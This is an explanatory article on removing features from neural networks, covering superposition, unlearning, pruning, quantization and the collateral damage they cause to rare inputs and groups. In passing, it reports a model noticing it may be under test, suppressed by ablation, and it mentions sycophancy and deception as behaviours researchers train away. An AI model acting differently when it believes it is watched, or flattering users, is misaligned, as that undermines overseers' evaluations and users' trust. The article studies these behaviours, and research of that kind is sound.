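# Removing features from neural networks: entangled representations and collateral damage

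## What it means to remove a feature from a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. The language models behind chatbots are neural networks, as are programs that sort photographs or generate pictures. Removing a feature from a network means changing it so that it no longer detects, stores or acts on one particular thing, such as a kind of object in a photograph, a body of knowledge about viruses, or a habit of flattering the user. Networks seldom keep such things separate, so removing one often harms others. Researchers call this unintended loss collateral damage.

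### Weights, neurons and activations

A neural network consists of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total, often one that replaces any negative total with zero. The result goes to neurons in the next layer. The weights start out random. Training runs examples through the network, computes a measure of error called the loss, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, repeating these steps an enormous number of times. Even a small language model has a great many weights. The smaller of the two models that Apple introduced in June 2026 to run directly on its devices has 3 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights.

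After training, a network's weights stay the same from one input to the next, but its activations change. A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for one input. Together they form a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. To remove a feature, an engineer can edit the weights, which changes the network permanently, or edit the activations as the network computes them, which has an effect only for as long as the edits continue.

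### Features as directions

A single neuron is the obvious place to look for a feature, and researchers have found neurons in image classifiers that are active only for pictures of cats. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) of DeepMind deleted neurons from such networks, singly and in groups, and measured how far accuracy fell. Deleting the cat neurons reduced accuracy no more than deleting neurons that responded to a confusing mix of images, which might include a burger, a giraffe and a house. Neurons that respond to several unrelated features are called polysemantic, and they are common.

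Researchers now usually model a feature as a direction in activation space, a particular mixture of many neurons. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of furriness. In a layer with only two neurons, the direction for furriness might be (0.6, 0.8). The furriness reading is the sum of each activation multiplied by the matching number in the direction. A photograph of a cat that produces activations of 2 and 1 has a reading of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0, while a photograph of a saucepan that produces 0.5 and 0 has a reading of 0.3. Neither neuron detects furriness by itself. Deleting the second one would only reduce the cat's reading to 1.2, and it would disturb every other feature whose direction draws on that neuron.

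*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), counts a direction as a feature only if its strength predicts that a property is present and altering it changes the behaviour that goes with the property. The survey treats the idea of features as directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, by Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), lists exceptions. For instance, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and erasing a single direction would flatten that circle and leave part of the information behind. Finding one direction that controls a behaviour also does not rule out others that contribute to it, as Barez and colleagues point out about the tendency of chatbots to refuse harmful requests.

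Superposition means that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes layers with only thousands of dimensions and models with millions of features. Entanglement is a broader term for the degree to which two features, or two bodies of knowledge, share directions, weights or processing steps. Superposition is one cause of it.

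### Five ways of taking something out

Engineers and researchers remove things from networks in five main ways, for quite different reasons.

- Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, and quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, so that the network becomes coarser throughout. Companies do this to save memory, time and electricity, as Apple did when it compressed its 2026 models to suit the chips they run on.
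- Ablation holds a neuron or a feature direction at zero, or at some other fixed value, while the network runs. Scientists use it to learn what a part contributes, and developers use gentler versions to test a product: by the account of Tim Hua, Anthropic's researchers turned down features linked to being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, and the model then mentioned less often that it might be in a test.
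- Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses a chosen subject, and knowledge editing overwrites a single fact with another. Safety researchers want to unlearn subjects that could help someone make a weapon, while editing offers a way to correct a fact that is wrong or out of date.
- Further training can weaken a behavioural trait, by rewarding or demonstrating a different way of responding. Companies turn to it when a product behaves badly, as in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable and began testing fixes, a sequence set out in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.
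- Designers can also reserve a small part of a network for one subject from the start, confine what the network learns about that subject to the reserved part, and delete the part after training. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did this with biology, because the usual alternative of keeping dangerous texts out of the training data depends on labels that are expensive and often wrong.

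Pruning and quantization are meant to make a network smaller, and any feature lost in the process is a side effect. In the other cases, someone has chosen something specific to remove, and success depends on whether it is actually gone.

### Judging a removal by two measurements

Evaluating a removal requires measuring both how much of the target feature is gone and how much of everything else was lost. One measurement isn't enough, because setting every weight to zero would remove any feature completely, and leaving the network unchanged would preserve everything else.

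Researchers measure unlearning on two datasets. The forget set holds the material whose influence they want to remove, and the retain set holds material on which performance should stay the same. Shilov and colleagues, for example, used Wikipedia's biology articles as the forget set and tracked the loss on articles about other subjects. A clean removal raises the loss on the forget set and leaves the loss on the retain set unchanged. Most methods have a setting that controls the strength of the removal, and increasing it tends to raise both losses. A comparison between models is therefore fair only at the same level of forgetting. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) compares its models this way.

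It is hard to tell whether the target feature has been removed, because it can disappear from the output and remain inside the network. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained very small networks to compress and reconstruct a list of features, then trained them to stop reporting one of these. The networks' ability to detect that feature dropped to 0.505, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Restoring one number, the bias on that output, to its earlier value raised detection to 0.815. The signal was still there, just below the level at which the output switches on.

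Measuring the rest goes wrong in another way, through averaging. Take an invented image classifier that gets 90% of its inputs right, and suppose that after pruning it gets 89% right. That looks like a bargain. Now suppose that one group of images makes up 2% of the inputs, and that accuracy on this group has fallen from 80% to 30%. Out of 10,000 images, the counts would be these:

| | Images | Correct before | Correct after |
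|---|---|---|---|
| Rare group | 200 | 160 | 60 |
| Everything else | 9,800 | 8,840 | 8,840 |
| All images | 10,000 | 9,000 | 8,900 |

The whole one-point fall comes from the rare group, and accuracy on all other images is unchanged. For anyone who depends on the rare group, the classifier is now wrong more than twice as often as it is right. A hundred extra mistakes spread evenly over all the images would have lowered the average by the same one point, so the average alone does not show which happened.

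Companies often report such averages. In July 2026 the startup PrismML released compressed versions of a 27.8-billion-parameter language model, reducing it from about 54GB to as little as 3.9GB, according to Quartz's *PrismML says it compressed a 27-billion-parameter model from 54GB to under 4GB*. The company reported that the higher-quality version kept more than 95% of the original's benchmark performance. It also said that factual knowledge degrades sooner than reasoning or coding, which can't be inferred from the 95% figure.

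Unlearning can also damage knowledge the model is meant to keep. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) compares a model's answers before and after unlearning and finds that the retained examples whose internal representations lie closest to the forgotten ones change most. A retain set made up mainly of distant examples will therefore make almost any method look harmless. Even careful experiments use fairly coarse checks for this damage. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents train away ten unwanted behaviours, including deception and sycophancy (caving in to a user's stated belief). They rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's score on one of three general tests covering academic knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. That rule catches a broad decline but could miss a collapse in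 a narrow subject that the tests barely cover.

### The comparison with pleiotropy

Pleiotropy, the influence of one gene or mutation on several traits, is the biological counterpart of a shared part. For example, David, Menotti-Raymond and colleagues (2014), in *Endogenous Retrovirus Insertion in the KIT Oncogene Determines White and White spotting*, traced one kind of all-white coat in cats to a fragment of viral DNA in a gene called *KIT*. Many cats with this coat are also deaf, because pigment cells spread through the embryo from a common source to the skin and hair but also to the inner ear, where hearing depends on them. Albino cats are white because of a different gene and hear normally, so the lack of colour does not itself cause the deafness. Tautz, Pallares and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mendel*, describe genes that affect only one trait as the exception.

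A feature of a neural network that looks useless or harmful may persist because it shares weights with useful features, much as deafness persists in white cats because it shares a mutation with the coat color that breeders want. Training changes weights in ways that lower the total loss. If the weights behind a harmful feature also serve useful ones, weakening them could raise the loss, so training would leave them in place. Alternatively, the feature may persist because nothing in training ever pushed against it. Removing the feature should damage something useful in the first case, but do almost no damage in the second.

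The comparison between genes and weights has at least one practical basis. *Sparse dictionary learning recovers pleiotropy from human cell fitness screens* (Pan, Kwon et al., 2021) describes the effect of disabling a gene as a sum of effects on several biological functions, and uses a mathematical technique called dictionary learning to identify those functions. Sparse autoencoders, which many researchers use to split a network's activations into separate features, come from the same family of techniques. But sharing a method doesn't establish a shared cause, and genes could resemble weights in how researchers analyse them without resembling them in why they keep a harmful trait.

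### Three views of how tightly features are bound

Researchers disagree about how much of the collateral damage is avoidable. Some think that features are mostly separable and that crude tools cause the damage. Sparse autoencoders give this view some support. They have recovered millions of distinct features from large models, many of them much easier to interpret than single neurons, although Barez and colleagues caution that many of the extracted features may play no causal role. Shilov and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, then deleted the part they had reserved for biology. At any given loss on other subjects, the model was worse at biology than models trained without the biology articles. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%.

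Other researchers think the entanglement follows from limited capacity. A layer with more features than dimensions has to overlap some of them, and then no tool can remove an overlapping feature without affecting others. In the extreme case, described by Samanta and colleagues, two features occupy opposite ends of a single axis, and no linear edit of the representation can remove one and preserve the other. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) makes a related argument for image generators. It derives a minimum amount of collateral damage that grows with the overlap between a concept and its neighbours, then tests this prediction on five concepts. The estimated overlap ranged from 0.27 for castles to 0.89 for dogs, and removing the more entangled concepts did more harm to related ones.

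A third group emphasizes training. In a different image generator, the overlap for castles was 0.72. The second network may bind castles more tightly, or the two estimates may be on different scales. Wybitul and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They trained six language models on the same Wikipedia text, using the method of Shilov and colleagues for anywhere from none to all of the training steps, but without deleting the reserved part. The more the training had separated biology from other subjects, the less the models lost on those subjects when biology was unlearned afterwards. With two of three unlearning methods, the best-separated models lost about a quarter as much on other subjects as the most entangled one. With the third method, the most entangled model lost only about 1.3 times as much as the best-separated ones, a difference within the margin of error. The researchers acknowledge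 that the altered training may have changed more than entanglement. The result is also compatible with limited capacity, because these models had to separate only biology, about 3.7% of their training text, and it remains unclear how many subjects a network can keep apart at once.

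## Why features share neurons, and what that predicts when one is removed

How many subjects a network can keep apart depends partly on how its layers store features. If every feature had its own neuron, a layer would fill up quickly, but removing a feature would only require deleting its neuron. Superposition, in which features share neurons, makes clean removal harder. The added difficulty can be partly calculated, and it is smaller in a wide layer than small examples suggest.

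### Storing features and reading them back

The standard model treats a layer's activation vector, h, as a sum. Each feature has a value f for the current input, which is zero when the feature is absent, and a fixed direction w with one number for each neuron. The layer adds up every value times its direction:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

To read feature 1, a later layer takes the dot product of h and w₁, the same multiply-and-add that gave the furriness reading earlier. If every direction has length 1, the result is

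w₁ · h = f₁ + f₂(w₁ · w₂) + f₃(w₁ · w₃) + …

Only f₁ is useful to the later layer. The remaining terms are interference, the false signal that other features add to the reading of this one. The size of the interference depends on the overlap between directions, w₁ · w₂, which is 0 for directions at right angles, 1 for identical ones and −1 for opposite ones. A layer with m neurons can have at most m directions at right angles to each other, so superposition always causes some interference.

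How much harm the overlap does depends on how often features are active together, and most features are rare. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses its own authors as an example. Language models have information about several of them, whose names presumably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads).

### Two features in one dimension

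A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describes the smallest case, in which two features, A and B, share a single dimension. Each feature is 1 (active) with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The activation is h = A − B, so it is 1 when only A is active, −1 when only B is active, and 0 when both or neither are.

A linear decoder can only rescale and shift h. A and B contribute equally to the variance of h, so a linear decoder leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained, no matter how rare the features are. A ReLU decoder uses the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to estimate A as ReLU(h) and B as ReLU(−h). Both estimates are correct unless A and B are active at once. If each feature is active with probability p, the ReLU decoder explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance,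 which is 89% when p = 0.1 and 99% when p = 0.01.

If the network instead gives A the whole dimension and drops B, the expected squared error is p, compared with 2p² for sharing. Sharing gives a lower error whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 its error is one fiftieth as large.

Projecting out a direction subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it. If features A and B point in opposite directions, projecting out A's direction erases B too, as in the extreme case that Samanta and colleagues describe. A nonlinear edit can avoid this. If h is the activation's component along that direction, positive for A and negative for B, then replacing every positive h with zero removes A and leaves B's reading unchanged. So the collateral damage depends on the editing method as well as on how the features are packed, at least when the packing is this simple.

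### What training does with too many features

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds such arrangements on its own. They generated inputs made of n artificial features, each equal to zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network compressed the n values into m numbers, h = Wx, then tried to reconstruct them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each column of the weight matrix W is one feature's direction, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of biases. The loss was the squared error on each feature, weighted by an importance the researchers assigned. Because they had defined the features, they could read the true directions directly from W, which nobody can do with a language model.

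One set of networks had 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. Without a ReLU, the networks kept only the five most important features, however rare the features were. With a ReLU, they did the same when features were usually active. As features became rarer, the ReLU networks stored more than five, at first by placing less important features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Eventually even the most important features shared dimensions with others.

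In toy networks with two features and one dimension, the second feature was either not represented, shared the dimension with the first, or had it to itself. The network switched abruptly between these outcomes as the second feature's rarity and importance varied. In larger networks, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features settled into small regular shapes such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. Many of these groups lay at right angles to each other, so a feature interfered only with the few others in its group. If real networks did this, removing a feature would harm only those few. Elhage and colleagues doubt that the shapes carry over to real networks, and think there is a good chance that they are partly specific to the toy model.

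Networks can also calculate with shared neurons. One network with 40 neurons was trained to output the absolute values of 100 features. Calculating each absolute value separately takes two neurons, so 40 neurons would be enough for only 20 features. When the features were rare enough, the network handled more features than it had neurons. Deleting one of its neurons would therefore disturb several calculations.

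### Taking red out of three colours

An example with three features in two dimensions shows how removing one feature affects the others. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) places three colours at 120 degrees to each other, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). The dot product of any two of these directions is −1/2. On a pure green input, the red and blue readings are both −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero, and the green reading is 1. The layer recovers each colour exactly as long as only one is present.

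Two obvious ways to damage this layer are to project out the red direction and to delete the second neuron, which holds the second coordinate. Each cell below gives the red, green and blue readings, in that order, after ReLU.

| Input | Before | After projecting out red | After deleting the second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure red | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Pure green | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
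| Pure blue | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |

Projecting out red removes it completely and weakens green and blue by a quarter. Green and blue now lie at opposite ends of one axis, like A and B above, and a later layer could repair the loss by multiplying both readings by 4/3. Without that repair, a later neuron with a threshold of 0.8 would stop responding to either.

Deleting the second neuron leaves red intact but makes green and blue identical, so no later layer can tell them apart, even if it is retrained.

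Yellow, which is red plus green, gives a reading of 0.5 for each colour because the two interfere. Projecting out red raises the green reading to 0.75, closer to its true value of 1. The same edit weakens green when it appears alone and strengthens it when it appears with red, so a test using only yellow inputs would show an improvement.

### A thousand dimensions

In general, projecting out a direction r reduces the reading of a feature with direction w from 1 to 1 − (w · r)². For the colours, that is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. In a wide layer the overlaps are usually much smaller. The squared coordinates of a random unit-length direction in m dimensions add up to 1 and are equal on average, so its mean squared overlap with any other direction is 1/m. Removing one of 1,000 dimensions reduces the remaining features' squared length by 0.1% on average, and removing 100 reduces it by 10%.

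Some features lose more than the average, but if the directions are random, the difference is small. With a million random directions in 1,000 dimensions, roughly 1,600 would overlap a given direction by more than 0.1. The largest overlap would be about 0.15, and that feature would lose about 2.4% of its reading. To lose half, a feature would have to lie within 45 degrees of the one being removed, which practically never happens by chance in a space that size. So if projecting out a single direction from a wide layer badly damages another ability, chance overlap is a poor explanation. Training probably put the two features close together, or the ability depended on the removed feature.

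Training can't remove the overlap entirely. According to Shi and colleagues, the mean squared overlap between n directions of equal length in m dimensions is at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). For three colours in two dimensions this minimum is 1/4, which the 120-degree arrangement achieves. For a million features in 1,000 dimensions it is 0.000999, almost exactly what random directions give. A network can reduce the overlap for some features, but only by increasing it for others.

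Interference between overlapping features seems to affect how well language models perform. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained toy networks much like those of Elhage and colleagues. When a network stored nearly all its features with overlap, the loss fell in proportion to 1/m, so doubling the width m halved the loss. This held for a wide range of assumptions about how common the features were. They then examined four families of open language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Squared overlaps between the directions for different tokens fell roughly as 1/m, and so did the part of the loss that depends on width, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 where the theory predicts 1. Neural scaling, the steady improvement of models as they grow, may therefore come partly from features overlapping less.

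The result also gives a rough estimate of how much a removal raises the loss. If deleting 10% of the dimensions were equivalent to training a network 10% narrower, the width-dependent part of the loss would rise by about 11%. The actual increase is probably larger, because a finished network that loses dimensions can't rearrange its features to suit the smaller width, as a network trained at that width can.

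### Crowding, shared use and duplication

Removing a feature can fail for three reasons. The first is crowding, which is superposition viewed as an obstacle to removal. The second is shared use, where two abilities need the same processing step. The third is duplication, where the network stores the feature in several places. Each calls for a different remedy.

If features share neurons because of crowding, removing one should slightly damage many others, most of them unrelated to it. A wider layer reduces the damage, and so does training that discourages overlap. Elhage and colleagues note that penalizing the size of activations easily eliminates superposition in their toy networks but increases the loss.

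Shared use produces heavier damage in fewer places. Suppose that a network uses the same weights to carry digits when adding prices and when working out dates. Deleting those weights to stop it handling prices would also damage its work on dates. A wider network might still share the weights, because one procedure for carrying is enough. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe two features that share a dimension as opposites. Both need doubling, and a single weight of 2 doubles them both. Setting that weight to zero to target one feature also stops the doubling of the other. Their note is informal, and they ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence, but this example depends only on arithmetic.

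Of the three, shared use is the closest to pleiotropy, since the *KIT* mutation in white cats would affect both coat and hearing however much room the genome had. Shared use may also explain some of the damage to related material. In the toy networks, features that tended to occur together received directions at right angles when there was room, while features that never occurred together shared an axis. Crowding of that kind would damage concepts that have little to do with the target, but the image generators in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* got worse at concepts related to the one removed.

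When neurons duplicate each other, by contrast, removing one does little damage but also fails to remove the feature. If two neurons each send a signal of 1 to a later neuron that switches on at 0.5, deleting either one leaves the later neuron on. Something like this may happen as models grow. Shi and colleagues report an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues (2023) switched off a neuron that responded to French text. The loss rose by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model may have had other neurons doing the same work, or it may have relied on that neuron less for some other reason. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations.

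A single removal can run into all three. If the behaviour persists after someone deletes a feature, deleting more directions until it stops deals with duplication but makes crowding worse.

### Recovering overlapping directions

Someone who wants to remove a feature from a real network has to find its direction first, and superposition rules out the usual statistical methods. Principal component analysis, for instance, returns at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder gets around this limit. It is a second network that takes the activation vector h and computes a much longer list of numbers, the latents:

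z = ReLU(Uh + b)

The autoencoder then rebuilds the activation as Dz + c. The columns of the matrix D form a dictionary of candidate feature directions, and U, b and c are other learned weights and biases. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt activation while keeping most latents at zero, either by penalising active latents or by allowing only a fixed number per input.

The second requirement is needed because, with more directions than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write h as a combination. If the network's features are rarely active, the combination that uses the fewest directions has a good chance of being the one the network used. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, so it doesn't show how many features the network has. Shi and colleagues mention a dictionary of 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, of which only about 12 million were ever active.

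A good dictionary can also be used to remove a feature with less damage to the others. In the colour example, yellow produces the activation (0.5, 0.87), which an ideal dictionary would decompose into one part red and one part green. Subtracting one part red, (1, 0), leaves (−0.5, 0.87), which is pure green at full strength. On a pure green input, the red latent is zero, so the subtraction changes nothing. Projection, by contrast, would remove green's component along the red direction in both cases.

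All of this depends on getting the amounts right. Colours in this layer can be recovered only if at most two of the three are present. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that a dark red and a medium salmon, which mixes all three, map to the same point. Even with two colours present, a simple readout can be wrong, as with yellow's readings of 0.5 and 0.5. Real dictionaries are less tidy still, and often merge or split features.

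### How much superposition is there?

Polysemantic neurons are common, but they don't prove that a network uses superposition. If two features lie at right angles to each other and are rotated 45 degrees relative to two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features don't interfere with each other. Deleting either neuron would damage both features. Someone who knew the features' directions could easily remove one by projecting out its direction, which would leave the other intact, even though the network looks entangled when examined neuron by neuron.

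Neurons can also become polysemantic by accident. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues review, studied networks with at least as many neurons as features, so no features had to share a neuron. Random starting weights sometimes favoured the same neuron for several features. Noise, or a penalty that encourages sparse activations, could then keep those features on that neuron for the rest of training. Researchers call this incidental polysemanticity. It matters for removal because it suggests that some sharing could be avoided without reducing the network's capacity.

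Superposition doesn't seem to take hold in some tasks. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested small networks that sort or reverse sequences, giving them fewer and fewer dimensions. The networks packed their features more tightly until they reached about one feature per neuron, after which their performance fell and then collapsed. This is probably because these tasks use every part of the input every time, so no feature is rare enough to share a neuron. The result is exploratory, but it fits the arithmetic of A and B, where sharing helps only for features that are usually absent.

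The evidence for superposition in large trained models is mostly indirect. Liu and colleagues treated tokens as the features and examined only the final matrix, which turns activations into predictions. They did not measure the layers in between. Shi and colleagues found no study that had listed a trained network's features, shown that each could be read to a stated accuracy, and counted more features than the layer had dimensions. They consider it an open question whether superposition is a true description of trained models or just a useful one. It would be surprising if models that store so many rare facts did not use superposition, but it is unknown how much of the collateral damage in real networks comes from crowding.

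### Which features should suffer first

The toy models predict that networks give rarer features less space, which people who compress networks can test. When Elhage and colleagues stored five equally rare features in two dimensions, the feature vectors formed a regular pentagon. When they made one feature rarer than the others, it took up less space and the neighbouring vectors moved closer to it. Past a certain point, the network stopped representing it and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs. Liu and colleagues saw a similar ranking in networks with many features. Common features had vectors longer than 1 and nearly at right angles to each other, while rare features had shorter vectors that overlapped more.

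A rare feature therefore has a weaker signal and more interference even before compression. Pruning and quantization disturb the whole network, and a disturbance that a common feature can tolerate may be enough to make a rare one undetectable. On this account, compression should do most of its damage on the many kinds of input that each occur rarely, where it barely changes an average score.

Pruning may instead damage common features more than rare ones. Common features may draw on weights that many other features also use, so deleting weights anywhere is likely to affect them, while a rare feature may depend on a few weights that pruning happens to miss. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) propose this in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* to explain an unexpected result. They pruned three small language models, trained sparse autoencoders on the original and pruned versions, and counted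 a feature as surviving if both autoencoders had closely matching directions for it. When they set the smallest 30% of the weights in Gemma 3 1B to zero, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 14.6% of the most common fifth. Rarer features survived at higher rates in at least 15 of 17 comparisons.

That is a large effect, but it may come more from the autoencoders than from the models. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points shared fewer than 4% of their features, whereas those trained on the original and lightly pruned models shared 50–80%. That gap would make sense if the autoencoders for the original and pruned models started from the same random numbers, as the paper's use of a single reference seed suggests. A rarely active feature gets little training and may stay near its starting point, so rare features could match across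 autoencoders whatever pruning did to the model. Borobia and colleagues also switched off features one at a time, and those that had survived pruning affected the model's output no more than those that hadn't.

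## Pruning an image classifier and finding which inputs pay for it

Image classifiers are useful for testing whether compression harms rare features first. They are small enough for researchers to train dozens of copies, and every test image has a label, so researchers can list exactly which images a pruned network gets wrong. Whether rare features are harmed first depends partly on how pruning picks the weights to delete.

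### How pruning chooses weights

Sparsity is the share of weights that pruning sets to zero. The simplest method, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero, and further training usually lets the remaining weights compensate. A weight near zero usually adds little to a neuron's total, but it can matter, for example if it multiplies a very large activation. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* argues that magnitude pruning often deletes the wrong weights, because small ones can be necessary for low error.

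Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, replaced size with an estimate of how much the loss would rise. Deleting each weight in turn and rerunning the training data would take far too long, so they used an approximation. If each weight u changes by a small amount δu, the loss E changes by

δE = Σ gᵢδuᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢδuᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼδuᵢδuⱼ + higher-order terms

Here g is the slope of the loss with respect to a weight, h is its curvature, and the third sum covers pairs of different weights. Le Cun and colleagues dropped the first sum, because the slope is zero once training has settled. They dropped the third by assuming that the effects of separate deletions simply add up, and the higher-order terms by assuming that the loss is nearly quadratic. Deleting a weight means δu = −u, so its score is

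s = ½hu²

Optimal Brain Damage gives a score of 1 to a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 200, and a score of 0.25 to a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.5. It would therefore delete the weight of 1 first, whereas magnitude pruning would start with the weight of 0.1.

On a network with 2,578 adjustable weights that recognized handwritten digits, deleting weights by this score raised the loss much less than deleting them by size. The predicted rise matched the actual one for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights. After that, interactions between pairs of weights, which the score ignores, began to matter. If two weights do the same job, deleting either one looks safe, but deleting both is not. With retraining, Le Cun and colleagues could remove about 60% of the weights and keep almost the same performance.

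### What the average hides

The curvature in this score is an average over the training set. Suppose deleting weight A raises the loss by 0.01 on every input, while deleting weight B raises it by 2 on one input in a thousand and has no effect on the others. The average increase is 0.01 for A and 0.002 for B, so pruning removes B first.

A classifier's loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. A rise of 0.01 therefore takes a probability of 90% down to 89.1%, which hardly ever changes the answer. A rise of 2 takes 90% down to about 12%, which usually does. Pruning would keep B and cut A only if more than one in 200 inputs depended on B.

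Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights without using any data, but it may still remove weights that matter only for rare inputs. Training often includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If a weight matters for only one input in a thousand, few training steps push it back up, so it is likely to end up small.

*Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (Tran, Kim and colleagues, 2022) derives an upper bound on how much pruning can raise the loss for one group of inputs. Its leading term is the size of the gradient of that group's loss times the size of the change in the weights. Training ends where the gradient of the overall loss is zero, but the groups' gradients, weighted by their shares of the data, only have to cancel. If one group supplies 90% of the data and another 10%, with gradients g₁ and g₂, then 0.9g₁ + 0.1g₂ = 0. The smaller group's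 gradient is therefore nine times as large, so the same change to the weights can raise its loss much more.

The two slopes also point in opposite directions, so a small change that hurts one group helps the other. The algebra doesn't determine which group gains. Tran and colleagues found that the larger group gained when they pruned a network that classified faces by ethnicity. In their dataset, 42% of the people were labelled White and 7% were labelled Others. Accuracy for the White group held steady and even rose under heavy pruning, while accuracy for the Others group started much lower and fell sharply.

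### Thirty networks for each setting

Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights will disagree about some images, so comparing one pruned network with one unpruned network can't isolate the effect of pruning. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks for each setting. Their largest test used the standard ResNet-50 design on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They pruned some networks gradually by magnitude during training, and quantized others after training with no further adjustment.

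Each network's score on a class is its accuracy on that class minus its overall accuracy. For each class, Welch's t-test, which estimates whether two sets of measurements have different averages, compares the scores of the 30 pruned networks with those of the 30 unpruned ones. Because of the subtraction, a class counts as changed only if its accuracy changed by a different amount than overall accuracy did.

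For each image, they also found the most common prediction among the 30 unpruned networks and the most common among the 30 pruned ones. If the two differed, they called the image a Pruning Identified Exemplar. The definition doesn't use the correct label, so the pruned networks may be the ones that are right.

| Compression | Accuracy | Classes changed (of 1,000) | Exemplars (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
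| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit weights, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

At 90% sparsity, top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's top prediction is correct, fell by about four points. Accuracy on 637 classes changed significantly relative to the average, and 10.27% of the test images were exemplars. Some classes gained, but the average loss among the changed classes was far larger than the average gain.

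Some of these changes are due to chance. A test with a 5% threshold flags about 50 classes in 1,000 even if nothing has changed. Going from 32-bit to 16-bit weights hardly alters a network and lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points, yet 58 classes and 2,019 images were flagged as changed. Probably about as many would differ between any two groups of 30 networks. If so, pruning 30% of the weights had no detectable effect, and pruning 90% changed the predictions for about 3,100 images beyond this background level, or 6% of the test set.

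Quantization did much less damage than pruning to a similar size. Weights stored in 8 bits take up a quarter of the original space, and pruning 70% of the weights leaves 30% of them. Pruning at that level changed 372 classes, while 8-bit quantization changed at most 144.

The damage was also smaller when the task was easier. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, 90% pruning changed two classes and 2.16% of the images. Hooker and colleagues suspect that the network still had enough weights for this simpler task. On ImageNet, pruned networks also did worse on degraded photographs. On images with impulse noise (random black and white pixels), the unpruned network's accuracy was 42.23%, compared with 25.29% at 90% sparsity, a much bigger drop than on clean images.

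ImageNet is poorly suited to testing whether pruning hurts rare classes most, because most of its classes have similar numbers of training images. Face and medical datasets are far less balanced.

### Blond men and other small groups

In a follow-up, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained networks to decide whether the person in a photograph was blond. They used CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which blond men make up 0.85% of the training images and blond people not labelled male make up 14%. Pruning 95% of the weights reduced overall accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%. The error rates for separate groups moved as follows:

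| | Non-blond people classified as blond | Blond people missed |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.93% → 1.39% | 62.65% → 67.92% |
| Not labelled male | 4.12% → 4.39% | 19.09% → 26.78% |
| Young | 2.59% → 2.67% | 21.35% → 28.57% |
| Not young | 3.18% → 4.32% | 24.47% → 33.13% |

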